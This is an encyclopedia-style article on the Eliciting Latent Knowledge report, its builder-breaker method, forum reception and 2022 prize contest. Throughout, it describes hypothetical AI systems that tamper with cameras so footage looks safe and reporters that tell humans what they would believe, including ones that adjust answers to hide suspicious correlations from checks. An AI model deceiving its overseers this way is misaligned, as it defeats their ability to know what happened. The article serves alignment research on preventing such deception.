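# Reception of the Eliciting Latent Knowledge report and its prize contest

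## The problem, its authors and the forums where it appeared

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to answer straightforward questions honestly when it knows the answer and people cannot check it. It belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. The name comes from a long report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), *Eliciting latent knowledge*. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, put the report online as a Google document in December 2021. ARC announced it on two linked web forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where most of the discussion took place. The report describes the problem, proposes a series of training methods and explains how each could fail, but it contains no solution. In early 2022, ARC offered prizes for better ideas.

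People had been discussing similar problems for about ten years, mostly under the name "ontology identification", and the authors did not present theirs as new. They wanted to state it more precisely and show why it was hard.

### The diamond in the vault

The report's example is an AI that guards a diamond in a building called the SmartVault. The building is full of sensors and machinery that can stop a robber, and the AI operates the machinery because it is too complicated for the owner to work by hand. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. A search procedure then goes through many sequences and picks one whose forecast footage people would judge to be good. They can judge it without following the actions, by checking whether the footage shows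 the diamond still on its pedestal.

Some sequences of actions protect the diamond. Others replace it with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after the real one is gone. The footage looks equally good in both cases, so a search that selects for good footage could pick either kind. The owner could install more cameras, including some to watch the other cameras. Christiano and colleagues thought this was sensible but did not want to rely on it, because it might stop working against a sufficiently sophisticated system. They also disliked the owner needing ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself.

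Their approach uses information already inside the predictor. Suppose a robber is going to tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond, and the predictor correctly forecasts that image. Its computation must have taken the tampering into account somewhere, or the forecast would have been wrong. This information is "latent" because it does not appear in the predictor's output. To extract it, the designers add a second model, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" An honest "no" would be enough to reject a plan, even if nobody understood how the theft worked.

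The reporter needs training too, which requires correct answers. People can supply them in easy cases, for instance when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. The hope is that a reporter trained on easy cases will also answer honestly in hard ones. The authors initially found this plausible. But at least two different reporters would do perfectly on the easy cases. The direct translator says what the predictor's internal state implies is true. The human simulator says what a person looking at the sensors would believe.

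| | The robber fails | The robber takes the diamond and fakes the picture |
|---|---|---|
| What the camera shows | Diamond on its pedestal | Diamond on its pedestal |
| Where the diamond is | In the room | Gone |
| Can people check? | Yes, so the case can go into the training data | No, so nobody can label it correctly |
| Direct translator: "Is the diamond in the room?" | Yes | No |
| Human simulator: "Is the diamond in the room?" | Yes | Yes |

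The training data can also include clumsy thefts. If the false picture that the robber hangs in front of the lens slips, a person will notice, and both reporters answer "no".

Let *t(x)* be the true answer in situation *x* and *h(x)* the answer a person would give after watching the footage. The training set holds only situations where *t(x)* = *h(x)*. An honest reporter, which has learned *t*, and a human simulator, which has learned *h*, therefore make no errors in training, and the data favour neither. They differ only where *t(x)* ≠ *h(x)*, which is where a person's label would be wrong. If a mislabelled case gets into the training set, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and scores better than the honest reporter.

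To make the two reporters more concrete, the report supposes that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which and probabilities attached. The human's net might have a variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's might instead have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever is at that point. The direct translator goes through the points, finds the diamond, and sets the human's variable accordingly. The human simulator instead takes the actions and the forecast footage and works out what a person would infer from them. Translation is easy in this case, even though the two nets describe the world with different variables. Such a difference between an AI's concepts and people's is called an ontology mismatch.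 The authors were most worried about messy mismatches, where the AI's internal workings might not correspond to anything a person would recognise as a concept.

The report also requires the modified AI to do its original job about as well as an AI trained in the ordinary way, with no provision for honesty, to run in similar time and to need a similar amount of computation to train. When asked a question, it must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another. The authors had no formal definition of knowledge, but thought they could do without one for the time being because every method so far failed in cases where nobody would dispute what the AI knew. They would not judge proposals on borderline questions, such as whether a robber who replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years has stolen it.

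### Worst cases, builders and breakers

ARC judged proposals by a worst-case standard, under which a proposal fails if anyone can describe one consistent situation, however unlikely, in which it would not work. ARC acknowledged that real neural networks are messier than Bayes nets, but a predictor that worked like a Bayes net is logically and physically possible, so a training method has to cope with it. ARC gave two main reasons for being so strict. Methods that work on AI systems of roughly human ability might break down soon after systems pass that level, with little warning and little time to find replacements. Thinking through a simple imaginary case is also much quicker than running an experiment, and present-day models may be too weak to show the problem at all. Anyone objecting to a proposal had to argue that the AI understood the question, gave a clearly wrong answer and knew that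 it was wrong. ARC also disregarded contrived failures, such as a reporter that answers correctly except in the year 2022, when it says "banana", because it expected ordinary training techniques to prevent them. Even with these limits, a method could fail the test and still work on every AI that anyone ever builds.

The builder-breaker method turns the standard into a game. A builder proposes a training strategy, such as training the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence. A breaker describes a situation in which the strategy might fail, such as one where the predictor and the human use different Bayes nets. The builder says what the reporter should do there (translate directly), and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the training could produce instead (the human simulator). The builder may object that the situation makes no sense and ask for more detail until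 a contradiction turns up. If none does, the builder has to propose another strategy. Christiano had described the same method in an earlier post, *My research methodology*, and the report compares its role to that of proof in theoretical fields or experiment in empirical ones. Christiano and colleagues hoped the game would end either with a strategy that seemed to work on paper and was ready for testing, or with a case that defeated every strategy and cast doubt on whether ELK was possible.

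### The authors and ARC

Paul Christiano earned his doctorate in statistical learning theory at the University of California, Berkeley, and later ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, according to the profile *Paul Christiano* from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. He left OpenAI at the end of January 2021 and announced ARC on 27 April. In the field he was best known for iterated amplification, a plan for supervising AI on tasks too hard for a person to judge. The plan is to split such a task into smaller and smaller parts until a person can judge the smallest ones directly. In August 2021, the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* recommended four introductory series of posts to newcomers, including Christiano's on amplification. ELK grew out of that work. Christiano had spent some time looking for obstacles to amplification and related plans, and by the time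 of the report he thought the most severe were those that would remain even if the plans otherwise succeeded.

Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, not ARC, but a footnote in the report credits her with having "collaborated extensively" on the writing. In a public question session in early 2021, she introduced herself as a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy and mentioned a draft report on AI timelines that she had released the previous September. Most people in the field knew her for that draft, on "biological anchors", which is a probabilistic model of when AI might transform the world. Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, devoted a long interview to it. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a review from early 2022, describes Open Philanthropy as a big foundation in the effective altruism movement (whose members try to work out how to do the most good), with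 $20 billion and "probably the majority of money in the field" of AI safety. Open Philanthropy also funded ARC, giving it over $260,000 by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*.

Mark Xu was ARC's other researcher. LessWrong readers also knew him for his 2021 essay *Strong Evidence is Common*, which topped the forum's vote on that year's best posts, as reported in *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*.

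Christiano and Xu were the only researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In *ARC is hiring!*, they said they hoped to hire one or two more people in early 2022, at salaries of $150,000 to $400,000 a year, and were open to applicants with no research background. They said the ELK report was probably the best way to understand their work, and they most wanted people who were excited about proposing the kinds of algorithms and counterexamples it described. *ARC's first technical report*, the post announcing the ELK report, linked to the vacancies and invited questions throughout December, "no matter how basic or confused".

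### How the forums rank posts

LessWrong is a discussion site that the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its stated subject is better reasoning and decision-making, but many of its members have long been interested in AI. The Alignment Forum dates from 2018 and is only for alignment research. The same team runs both sites on one database. Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, and Alignment Forum members can promote LessWrong posts and comments to the Alignment Forum if they think them good enough. In August 2021 the Alignment Forum had only 50 to 100 members, though outsiders could submit work for review. The AI Alignment Forum describes its voting as a distributed form of peer review and calls a well-run website more promising for the field than journals and conferences.

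Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the total is a post's karma. A user's own karma is the sum of the karma on everything they have written, and users with more of it have stronger votes. On the scale that jimrandomh and others set out on LessWrong, an ordinary vote counts for one point, or two once the voter has 1,000 karma. A strong vote, made by pressing the button for longer, counts for one point from a newcomer, 6 from someone with 1,000 karma, 10 at 25,000 and 16 at 500,000. The same score can therefore come from very different numbers of voters. The announcement of the ELK report stands at 230 points on LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* page. With no votes against, that could mean 230 newcomers, 115 users with 1,000 karma casting ordinary votes, or 23 users with 25,000 karma casting strong votes. The Alignment Forum keeps a separate count for its own members' votes.

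Karma also affects how long a post stays visible. LessWrong's front page sorts new posts by a formula that weighs score against age, so a post with many early votes stays near the top longer and has more chance of attracting more votes. Moderators also pick about three posts a week as "curated", mark them with a star and send them to a mailing list, which had more than 30,000 subscribers by January 2025.

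In the site's annual Review, users judge which posts from a calendar year turned out to be important contributions. It takes place about a year after that year ends, when any initial excitement should have worn off. The Review begins with a preliminary vote, open only to people whose accounts are older than the year under review. A voter can give a post a weight of 1, 4 or 9, positive or negative, which uses 1, 10 or 45 points respectively. Each voter has 500 points, enough for 500 posts at weight 1 but only 11 at weight 9. If a voter goes over 500, all their votes are scaled down in proportion.

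A month of written reviews follows. *The 2021 Review Phase* requires a post to have at least one review to reach the final ballot, and offers cash for useful reviews, in practice mostly between $50 and $200. Authors may review their own posts, and many do. For the posts of 2021, 238 people voted. Of the 452 nominated posts, 149 received a review. The moderators then gave prizes for the highest-ranked posts. According to *Prizes for the 2021 Review*, they mainly used a ranking in which users with 1,000 karma or more had three times the voting weight of everyone else. The ELK report came out in mid-December 2021, so it had been public for barely a year when nominations closed.

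## The report of December 2021 and its first readers

Most of the ELK report consists of rounds of the builder-breaker game. In the first round, the builder proposes training the reporter on easy cases, and the breaker objects that this could produce a human simulator. The builder can then look for training cases that the human simulator gets wrong, or penalise the simulator for something other than its answers. Christiano and colleagues tried three kinds of training data and five kinds of penalty, and found a counterexample to each.

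### Better training data

Someone who plans a theft knows what happened even if nobody watching does. The builder therefore has a trusted person operate the vault by hand, try to fool the people watching, and then label the case. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and uses one of them. An observer thinks of three others, sees no sign of them and concludes that the camera is fine. A reporter that copies the observer gets the case wrong. A more thorough human simulator, which checks for all hundred weaknesses, gets it right but still relies only on human knowledge. If the vault's AI corrupts the camera's memory through a quirk of transistors that no human understands, this reporter will answer that the diamond is safe.

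The builder's next idea is to teach people more, with AI help. Several existing plans aim at this, including Christiano's iterated amplification and debate, in which AIs argue opposing sides before a human judge. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes that such plans work as well as anyone could hope, so that honest AI assistants do science for people and explain the results. It argues that this might still take far more computation than training the predictor. The predictor gets its knowledge by gradient descent, the standard method of gradually adjusting a neural network's internal numbers to reduce its errors, while science proceeds by changes that people can follow. The report's example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does might need much more computation to train than a more powerful AlphaFold.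 A solution to ELK is allowed only slightly more computation than ordinary training, so that computation could run out while the predictor still knows things that people do not. A human simulator with all the knowledge that people had gained by then would pass every test and miss some thefts.

If gradient descent is much better at finding good models of the world, people could adopt the models it finds. A technique called imitative generalization would do this by searching for the change to a person's beliefs that lets them make the best predictions with AI assistance. The breaker objects that the best model may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", a problem called ontology mismatch. A person who adopted such a model could forecast the footage very well but could not label whether the diamond is in the room.

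Christiano and colleagues compared this to aliens handing us the code of the simulation we live in, along with a program that turns it into video of ourselves walking around. People might work out which parts of the code correspond to everyday objects, and it might be obvious when they had it right. The authors wanted a procedure that would recognise the right correspondence in any model, but they did not have one. The rest of the report is mostly about finding that correspondence.

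### Penalties on the human simulator

With a regularizer, training minimises *E* + *λP*, where *E* is a reporter's error on the training cases, *P* is the property to penalise and *λ* is the strength of the penalty. The direct translator and the human simulator both have *E* = 0, so the one with the lower *P* has the lower total for any positive *λ*. The builder therefore needs a property on which the direct translator always scores lower.

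Penalizing complexity looks promising because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think the world works, plus a method of reasoning with it. A direct translator only has to specify where each human concept appears in the predictor. The breaker replies that the size of the human model is fixed, while the predictor can grow. If the predictor reasons about atoms or fields, a rule for finding "a person in the room" among them could become very long.

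An appendix makes this more precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change by three simple rules. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in large blocks of the grid, and from these counts they infer objects that sit still, flicker or drift diagonally. The predictor tracks every cell, so its direct translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, while a human simulator stores only how the objects behave.

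Suppose, using invented numbers, that people recognise five kinds of object. The human simulator needs 400 bits for the behaviour of each kind and 1,000 bits for its method of reasoning, for a total of 3,000 bits. The direct translator needs 500 bits of general machinery plus one bit for every cell in each of the five patterns, or 500 + 5*n* bits if each pattern has *n* cells.

| Cells in each pattern | Direct translator | Human simulator | Lower penalty |
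|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 bits | 3,000 bits | Direct translator |
| 500 | 3,000 bits | 3,000 bits | Tie |
| 10,000 | 50,500 bits | 3,000 bits | Human simulator |

With *λ* at 0.001 per bit, the last row gives the direct translator a penalty of 50.5 and the human simulator a penalty of 3. Training therefore selects the human simulator, although both answered every training question correctly. Making the penalty ten times stronger or weaker would change the scores but not which one is selected. For simplicity, the example keeps the human simulator at a constant length. In the appendix it may also grow, but more slowly than the number of cells. A real human simulator might be even shorter, because a predictor that forecasts human behaviour already contains a model of people that the reporter could reuse. Christiano and colleagues admitted that adding layers of physics in this way was not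 very realistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity, but the counterexample still counts under the worst-case standard.

Another option is to penalise computation time. A human simulator has to reason through the human model to answer even one question, whereas a direct translator can look up something the predictor has already worked out. But looking things up may be slow in a predictor with 10 trillion variables, while the human simulator's work stays the same however large the predictor gets, provided the reasoning it needs is not too hard. Some reasoning is prohibitively hard, such as reading an encrypted message without the key, but that would defeat both reporters and so favour neither. The authors thought this counterexample left much more hope than the earlier ones, since someone might find training cases that give the direct translator a large enough speed advantage.

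The builder can also penalise a reporter for relying on late parts of the predictor's computation. The penalty would count all the computation behind whatever the reporter reads, plus the reporter's own. The predictor produces the forecast footage last, and a human simulator needs that footage. Suppose a robber takes the diamond and puts up a fake screen, which later rips. The direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the screen rips.

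This fails when the predictor works out what people will believe before it works out what is true. For example, a very competent robber might first fix the camera so that it always shows the diamond, then steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the camera is fixed, it is certain that people will think the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is. In this case it stops early and answers "yes", even if the robber then takes the diamond.

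The builder can also penalise reporters that work with many different predictors. A human simulator does, because it needs only the footage, while a direct translator is specific to one predictor and gives gibberish with most others. But to avoid the penalty, a bad reporter could store a description of the intended predictor and produce nonsense whenever it is attached to a different one. That description can be short if the predictor has billions of parts that all follow a few simple laws, as atoms do.

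The last kind of penalty compares a reporter's answers across many situations. In the report's example, the vault's AI repeatedly accesses a certain memory location, which people can see but do not know to be dangerous. The predictor correctly predicts that this leads to camera tampering 49% of the time and that the vault stops the robber 1% of the time, so the diamond looks safe in about half of all cases. People would expect tampering in only 1% of cases. A human simulator attributes the cases where the diamond looks safe equally to tampering and a real defence, so it reports each 25% of the time and almost never both together. The direct translator reports 49% and 1%, and treats the two events as unrelated. The strong negative correlation in the human simulator's answers therefore distinguishes it from the direct translator. A more sophisticated bad reporter could compute which correlations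 would look suspicious and adjust its answers to hide them. Christiano and colleagues called their case against consistency checks "very far from watertight".

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" expressed the most excitement about an approach that asks why a reporter's answers are consistent. A direct translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's own model is, while a human simulator's are consistent because it searches for a story that fits the footage. If training could tell these reasons apart, it could reward the right one. The report had no mathematical definition of a "reason" yet, and it described the approach as pretty vague.

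### The authors' odds and their practical advice

Despite these failures, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic. They saw "many promising and unexplored approaches" and not much reason yet to think that they were stuck. They had first thought that the hard part was finding any training objective that prefers the direct translator. Several of their penalties now seemed to do this in the simplest cases, and they were no longer sure that there was a fundamental difficulty rather than many technical ones. They hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem was hard.

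Christiano was the only author to give odds. He put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year, enough to change their whole picture of the problem, at 25%. The counterexamples all concern a predictor that reasons with a fixed model of the world. A real predictor might run its own learning or planning internally, a case the authors had not examined. They did not know whether the part they had studied made up 50% of the remaining difficulty or 5%.

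"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" described the potential benefits of solving the problem as large. If people could get honest answers to plain questions, such as whether the humans in a predicted future are alive and safe, they might be able to define a goal they would be happy for a powerful AI to pursue. People would judge only whether they were safe and free to grow wiser over the next day or so, and leave harder questions, such as what a good future looks like, to their future selves.

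A separate appendix gives advice for someone who has to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, without requiring a method that always works. The main recommendation is to train many different reporters and reject a plan if any one of them reports tampering. A reporter that has gone wrong will probably give the answer a person would give, so an alarming answer that no person would have given deserves attention even if only one reporter gives it. This argument fails if training rewards any of the reporters for sounding alarming or simply for being different.

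The report proposed training reporters with different combinations of complexity, speed and other penalties, and on different data. Some would learn from a small number of extremely careful labels, others from cases that skilled people had made as difficult as possible for a human simulator. Since mislabelled cases favour the human simulator, the report estimated that a reporter that needs 10,000 examples can tolerate an error rate significantly below one in 10,000. It suggested finding the few examples with an unusually large influence on the result and rechecking or discarding them. It described the approach as plausible in practice for straightforward cases, but almost certain to break down for large models that do their own planning internally.

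### The December discussion

In its announcement, the Alignment Research Center called the problem "central to alignment" and offered to answer basic questions. Readers took up the offer, and the announcement has about 90 comments. One person asked why anyone should think humans reason with Bayes nets, which is a premise of most of the counterexamples. Another asked whether ELK might be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm could solve every case. Others tried the builder's role of proposing solutions. One suggested replacing the reporter with a "terrifier", a model trained to find the additional sensor whose readings would most alarm a human reviewer. At least two people said they had only skimmed the report, and one of them added that they had not understood the details.

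Another reader restated the problem as one of partial observability, in which the person labelling a case sees only part of the world. An AI may then come to prefer bad states that look good, because controlling what the camera shows is easier than controlling everything else. The report deals only with questions that people already understand, not with the whole gap between what an AI knows and what people know. Its authors accepted that important things might happen that people had no way to ask about.

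LessWrong's moderators curated the post. The moderator who wrote the curation notice quoted the authors' statement that they were not stuck, and said it would be fantastic if this was true of a core alignment problem. This moderator found the report accessible and compelling but, not being an alignment researcher, did not feel qualified to judge how promising the work was, and relied on the authors' word about whether the problem was tractable. Another moderator, who had missed the chance to write the notice, also praised the explanation in a later comment, saying that Christiano's posts had usually seemed like single ingredients for an unknown recipe, and that the report was one of the first that felt like a full meal.

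The report's LessWrong score was high but not exceptional. With 228 points, it is joint 51st by karma among the 2021 posts in the site's archive. Its authors' earlier posts had also scored well. Cotra's March essay on aligning "narrowly superhuman" models has 186 points, and Christiano's announcement of ARC has 178. The announcement takes a minute to read and drew six comments, so most of its votes were probably for Christiano and the new organisation rather than for any argument in it.

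Full-length responses came more slowly. LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* page lists only two other posts from December. John Maxwell proposed using hypothetical sensors on 30 December, and Christiano published counterexamples to some early proposals the next day. In the comments, Maxwell had called the report unusually well motivated from a mainstream machine learning perspective and suggested a tournament for builders and breakers. ARC replied that it was already planning a narrower contest, for ELK proposals only.

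## The prize contest of January and February 2022

ARC opened the contest in the first week of January 2022, about three weeks after publishing the report, and set a deadline of 15 February. To win, an entrant had to describe a training strategy that survived every counterexample ARC had published so far. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any proposal that did so. The top prize of $50,000 was for a proposal that ARC had not already considered and that either looked promising enough or required a new idea to break. ARC would pay amounts in between for promising ideas it already knew, for new counterexamples and for work that clarified the problem in some other way.

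### What counted as a winning proposal

A proposal that failed to solve ELK still won a prize if ARC could defeat it only by making a new assumption about the world. Sam Marks, for example, proposed that a reporter's answers should change only slightly when the predictor's internal state changes slightly. ARC defeated this proposal by imagining a predictor in which tiny internal changes can represent large changes in the world. ARC had not needed that assumption before, so Marks won $20,000.

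The announcement listed nine assumptions that ARC had already used. Several came from the report's counterexamples, and others concerned the theft itself. One was that people may have no way to discover the tampering afterwards, because the AI has disconnected the camera and machinery from the real world and replaced them with a convincing simulation. Another was that undetectable tampering may have nothing recognisable in common with the tampering people catch, so they could not learn to spot it from those cases. A proposal had to work when all nine assumptions held at once, unless the entrant could show that some of them were impossible or contradicted each other.

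The list could grow during the contest. If several people sent in similar ideas, ARC might post the idea with a counterexample that later entries also had to address. An early entrant could therefore win with an idea that would have earned nothing a few weeks later. People could send in several proposals, but ARC guaranteed them only the prize for their best one. They could also email a rough outline and get a short verdict, such as that it might qualify but needed to be clearer. ARC warned that better training data alone was unlikely to be enough, and said it was most interested in penalties that depend on a model's internal structure.

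### ARC's purposes and Karnofsky's appeal

ARC said it had explored only a small fraction of the possible training strategies and thought many people could contribute. It said "a major purpose" of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, so it was willing to pay for ideas it already had. It also invited "dumb" questions, and the announcement drew more than a hundred comments. Some were detailed questions about the report's appendices. Others came from people new to the subject, one of whom suggested protecting the diamond with a two-metre plexiglass box with battery-powered sensors inside.

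Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of ARC's funder, Open Philanthropy, gave a different main reason for the contest. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Karnofsky (2022) wrote that it existed "mostly to find potential researcher hires for ARC". ARC's announcement does not mention recruitment, but Karnofsky was in a good position to know because he sat on ARC's board, as he disclosed in a footnote. ARC was also running a hiring round in early 2022.

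In the comments on Karnofsky's post, Mark Xu wrote that he would consider someone with a technical degree but no background in alignment a "pretty good fit" for alignment research if they produced a decent proposal after about 30 hours, with ten spent reading the report, ten clearing up confusions and ten looking for an idea. Someone who had already thought about alignment a lot should need two to eight hours, and he expected many existing researchers to need less than an hour. He added that failing to produce a proposal in that time did not show that someone would be a bad researcher.

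Karnofsky's post was mainly an appeal to people who did not expect to work at ARC. He argued that plenty of money and talent was available to reduce the risks from AI, but was hard to use well while so little was known about how difficult alignment would be. He thought theoretical research like ARC's could help answer that question, and that people who funded or recruited for such work should try some of it themselves, much as a donor might visit a charity before recommending it. ELK was a convenient place to start because the field was young, with little to read first, and because an entrant had to make only one move in a game with worked examples.

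Karnofsky acknowledged that the report was "extremely dense" and expected most people to spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules. But ARC was worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed, and Karnofsky described himself as "a bit desperate" to improve its chances of hiring well. ARC had originally planned to take entries until the end of January and said it might stop early if it received too many. One reader hesitated to start for that reason and suspected that Karnofsky's endorsement would make an early close more likely.

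### How much work an entry took

Karnofsky asked people how long they had spent on the problem and how far they had got. Several people answered, and Cotra replied with an estimate of how she would have done if she had come to the finished report as a reader.

| Person | Background | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | Almost no formal technical education, but many conversations about AI safety | 20 to 30 hours | Proposals that ARC judged worth $15,000 |
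| Ajeya Cotra | Co-author of the report, studied computer science | 20 hours (estimate) | A 50% chance of winning $5,000 (estimate) |
| Rohin Shah | Long experience in machine learning and alignment | About 5 hours of reading, then 1 hour | One rough proposal and a counterexample to it |
| Ben West | Manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism, some machine learning | One week off work | A proposal that escaped the report's counterexamples to penalties, but not a very similar one |
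| A machine learning engineer | About 7 years in the job | 2 hours | Two ideas, and doubts about whether to send them in |

Cotra calculated that spending 20 hours for an even chance of winning $5,000 would average 40 hours per prize, or $125 an hour, and more counting the chance of a larger award. Karnofsky's proposals would have earned him $500 to $750 an hour if ARC had been allowed to pay him.

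These reports come from only a few people, most of them well connected in the field, but they suggest that a capable person with a few free days could meet the bar for a $5,000 prize. They also show that winning a prize implied little about progress. Karnofsky said he now understood the report well enough to nitpick it, but had not found any "solutions" that excited him as substantive progress on alignment. West did not think his idea had brought humanity noticeably closer to solving the problem either, and felt he had learned most of what the week could teach him within three days. Even so, he came away more optimistic that people could solve alignment, partly, he said, because he had just read some very pessimistic arguments by Eliezer Yudkowsky.

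The contest also reached people who had never thought of themselves as potential researchers. A software engineer with about 15 years of experience, none of it in machine learning, wrote in the comments on *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* of having spent eight hours on the report and planning to take a day off to continue. The engineer had never before felt able to contribute to alignment. Another reader followed Karnofsky's post easily but found the counterexamples overwhelming, and asked for a live class.

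### The prizes

ARC announced its first awards along with the contest. It gave $11,000 to four people who had already suggested ideas: $5,000 to David Dalrymple, $3,000 to Ramana Kumar, $2,000 to John Maxwell and $1,000 to Yonadav Shavit. ARC had counterexamples to their ideas, which it added to the list that new entrants had to beat.

Dalrymple, known online as Davidad, asked ARC to give a quarter of his $5,000 prize to Scott Viteri, and believed that it did. In the comments on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, he estimated that he would have been half as likely to have his idea if he had not read an earlier comment by Viteri. He calculated the share from that estimate using the Shapley value, which divides a reward according to what each person adds, averaged over every order in which they could have joined. Viteri adds nothing if he comes first, because the idea was Dalrymple's, but raises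 the chance of the idea from 50% to 100% if he comes second. The average of 0 and 50% is 25%, or $1,250.

The first round of the contest proper covered entries sent before 14 January. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 proposals from 25 people and $70,000 in prizes. Marks won the largest prize, and Viteri, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and an anonymous entrant called P won $10,000 each. Jacob Hilton won $10,000 for one proposal and shared $5,000 with Holly Mandel for another. Maria Shakhova won $5,000. ARC counted eight winners but named seven people, perhaps because Hilton appears twice. ARC would also have given Karnofsky $15,000, but board members were not eligible.

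ARC received 197 proposals in all. *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. That total appears to include the first round, since ARC gives it for January and February and five of the seven first-round winners are on the final list. It probably excludes the earlier $11,000, because Kumar's $3,000 and Maxwell's $2,000 fit neither category. If so, ARC spent $285,000 on ELK prizes altogether.

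ARC gave prizes to about 16% of the proposals and honourable mentions to another 12%, or roughly 28% in total. An individual entrant's chances were better, because ARC did not pay separately for each proposal from the same person. Excluding honourable mentions, the prizes totalled $250,000, an average of about $7,800 each, and nobody won the $50,000 prize.

ARC was more generous in the first round than in the rest of the contest. If each line in its January announcement is one prize, seven of the first 30 proposals won (23%), and the average prize was $10,000. The other 167 proposals received 25 prizes (15%), averaging $7,200. ARC acknowledged that its standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest and that it made many "fuzzy judgment calls". It also said that failing to win a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value, since many interesting submissions did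 not get past the listed counterexamples.

The contest's 197 entries were a lot for this field. Christiano had helped run an earlier contest, the AI Alignment Prize, which rewarded work on any part of alignment. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano reported in *From Announcement* that its first round drew over 40 entries, "much more than we dared to hope for", and that they raised the prize money from a planned $5,000 to $15,000. According to LessWrong, its four rounds between 2017 and 2019 received 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries. The organisers' explanations there for the decline included a lack of prestige. The ELK contest drew about twice as many entries in six weeks as all four rounds combined, although it covered only one problem. It also paid far more, so it is unclear how much of the difference reflects interest in ELK rather than in the money.

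### Retreats and conversations in Berkeley

Akash Wasil entered the contest shortly after moving to Berkeley to learn about AI safety. About a year later, Wasil recalled that ELK had been one of the main topics of conversation there in January and February 2022. People compared training strategies over lunch and dinner and went on weekend retreats to work on the problem. For many junior researchers, ELK was a first chance to find out whether they were suited to theoretical work. Wasil guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with ELK, and quite plausibly more than 500.

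The number of entries supports at least the lower figure. The first round had 1.2 proposals per person, and at that rate the 197 proposals would have come from about 160 people, not counting those who read the report or argued about it without entering. Wasil credited ELK only partly for its influence on newcomers, because several other efforts to bring people into AI safety had grown at around the same time and newcomers had few concrete research problems to choose from. Wasil also had some sympathy for the view that so much attention to one problem had reduced independent thinking about alignment.

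In July 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants within the effective altruism movement, gave $72,000 for a research and networking retreat for the contest's winners, as Bergal (2023) reported in *April 2023*. The grant was equal to about a quarter of what ARC had paid out in prizes.

### What became of the entrants

If the contest was partly a search for researchers, Jacob Hilton is the clearest sign that it worked. ARC's staff page from September 2026 names five full-time researchers, and he is the only one on the published lists of winners. Christiano is not on those lists because he organised the contest. Hilton has a doctorate in set theory and came to ARC from OpenAI, where he worked on training models with human feedback, according to MATS's *Jacob Hilton*. He was already an experienced researcher, and there is no public account of whether the contest led to his job.

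Sam Marks was one of 31 fellows in the summer 2022 cohort of MATS. He later did postdoctoral research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and now leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, according to MATS's *Sam Marks*. The team's work is close to the theme of ELK because it looks for signs of trouble in a model's internal processes as well as in its behaviour. One problem the team studies, according to MATS, is detecting when language models lie. In late 2025, Marks posted work on eliciting secret knowledge from language models and on testing lie-detection methods.

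Other winners were already established when they entered or became so very soon afterwards. Beth Barnes and Victoria Krakovna each won a prize with colleagues, and *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort*, which was taking applications that October, listed both as mentors. The contest may have done more for people who did not win. When Wasil started on ELK in January 2022, he asked a friend from university to come to Berkeley and work on it with him. The friend came, stayed to train in technical AI safety, and was a research resident at Anthropic by the time Wasil wrote about it.

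## What the 197 proposals contained

ARC's results post covers about 90% of the contest entries and sorts them into families according to the counterexample that defeats them. Most families keep the report's plan of adding a term that favours the direct translator to the training objective, and they differ mainly in what that term measures.

### Ideas that earned honourable mentions

A proposal could win at most an honourable mention if ARC could defeat it with an assumption already on its list. The main assumption was that human simulation can be simpler and faster than direct translation by any margin. Let *h* measure the complexity and computation of the human simulator, *d* that of the direct translator, and *c* that of any extra machinery the human simulator needs to get round a new penalty. Training still favours the human simulator whenever *h* + *c* < *d*, and the breaker may make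 *d* as large as necessary. Forcing the human simulator to do a fixed amount of extra work therefore does not ensure that training favours the direct translator.

Some entrants noticed that a direct translator's answers should vary more than a human simulator's, because they can differ between situations with identical footage. Training could reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or that respond strongly to changes in the predictor's internal state. ARC's counterexample is a human simulator that uses the internal state as a source of randomness to choose one of the situations a person would think possible given the footage. Its answers vary a lot but contain no information about the diamond beyond what is in the footage.

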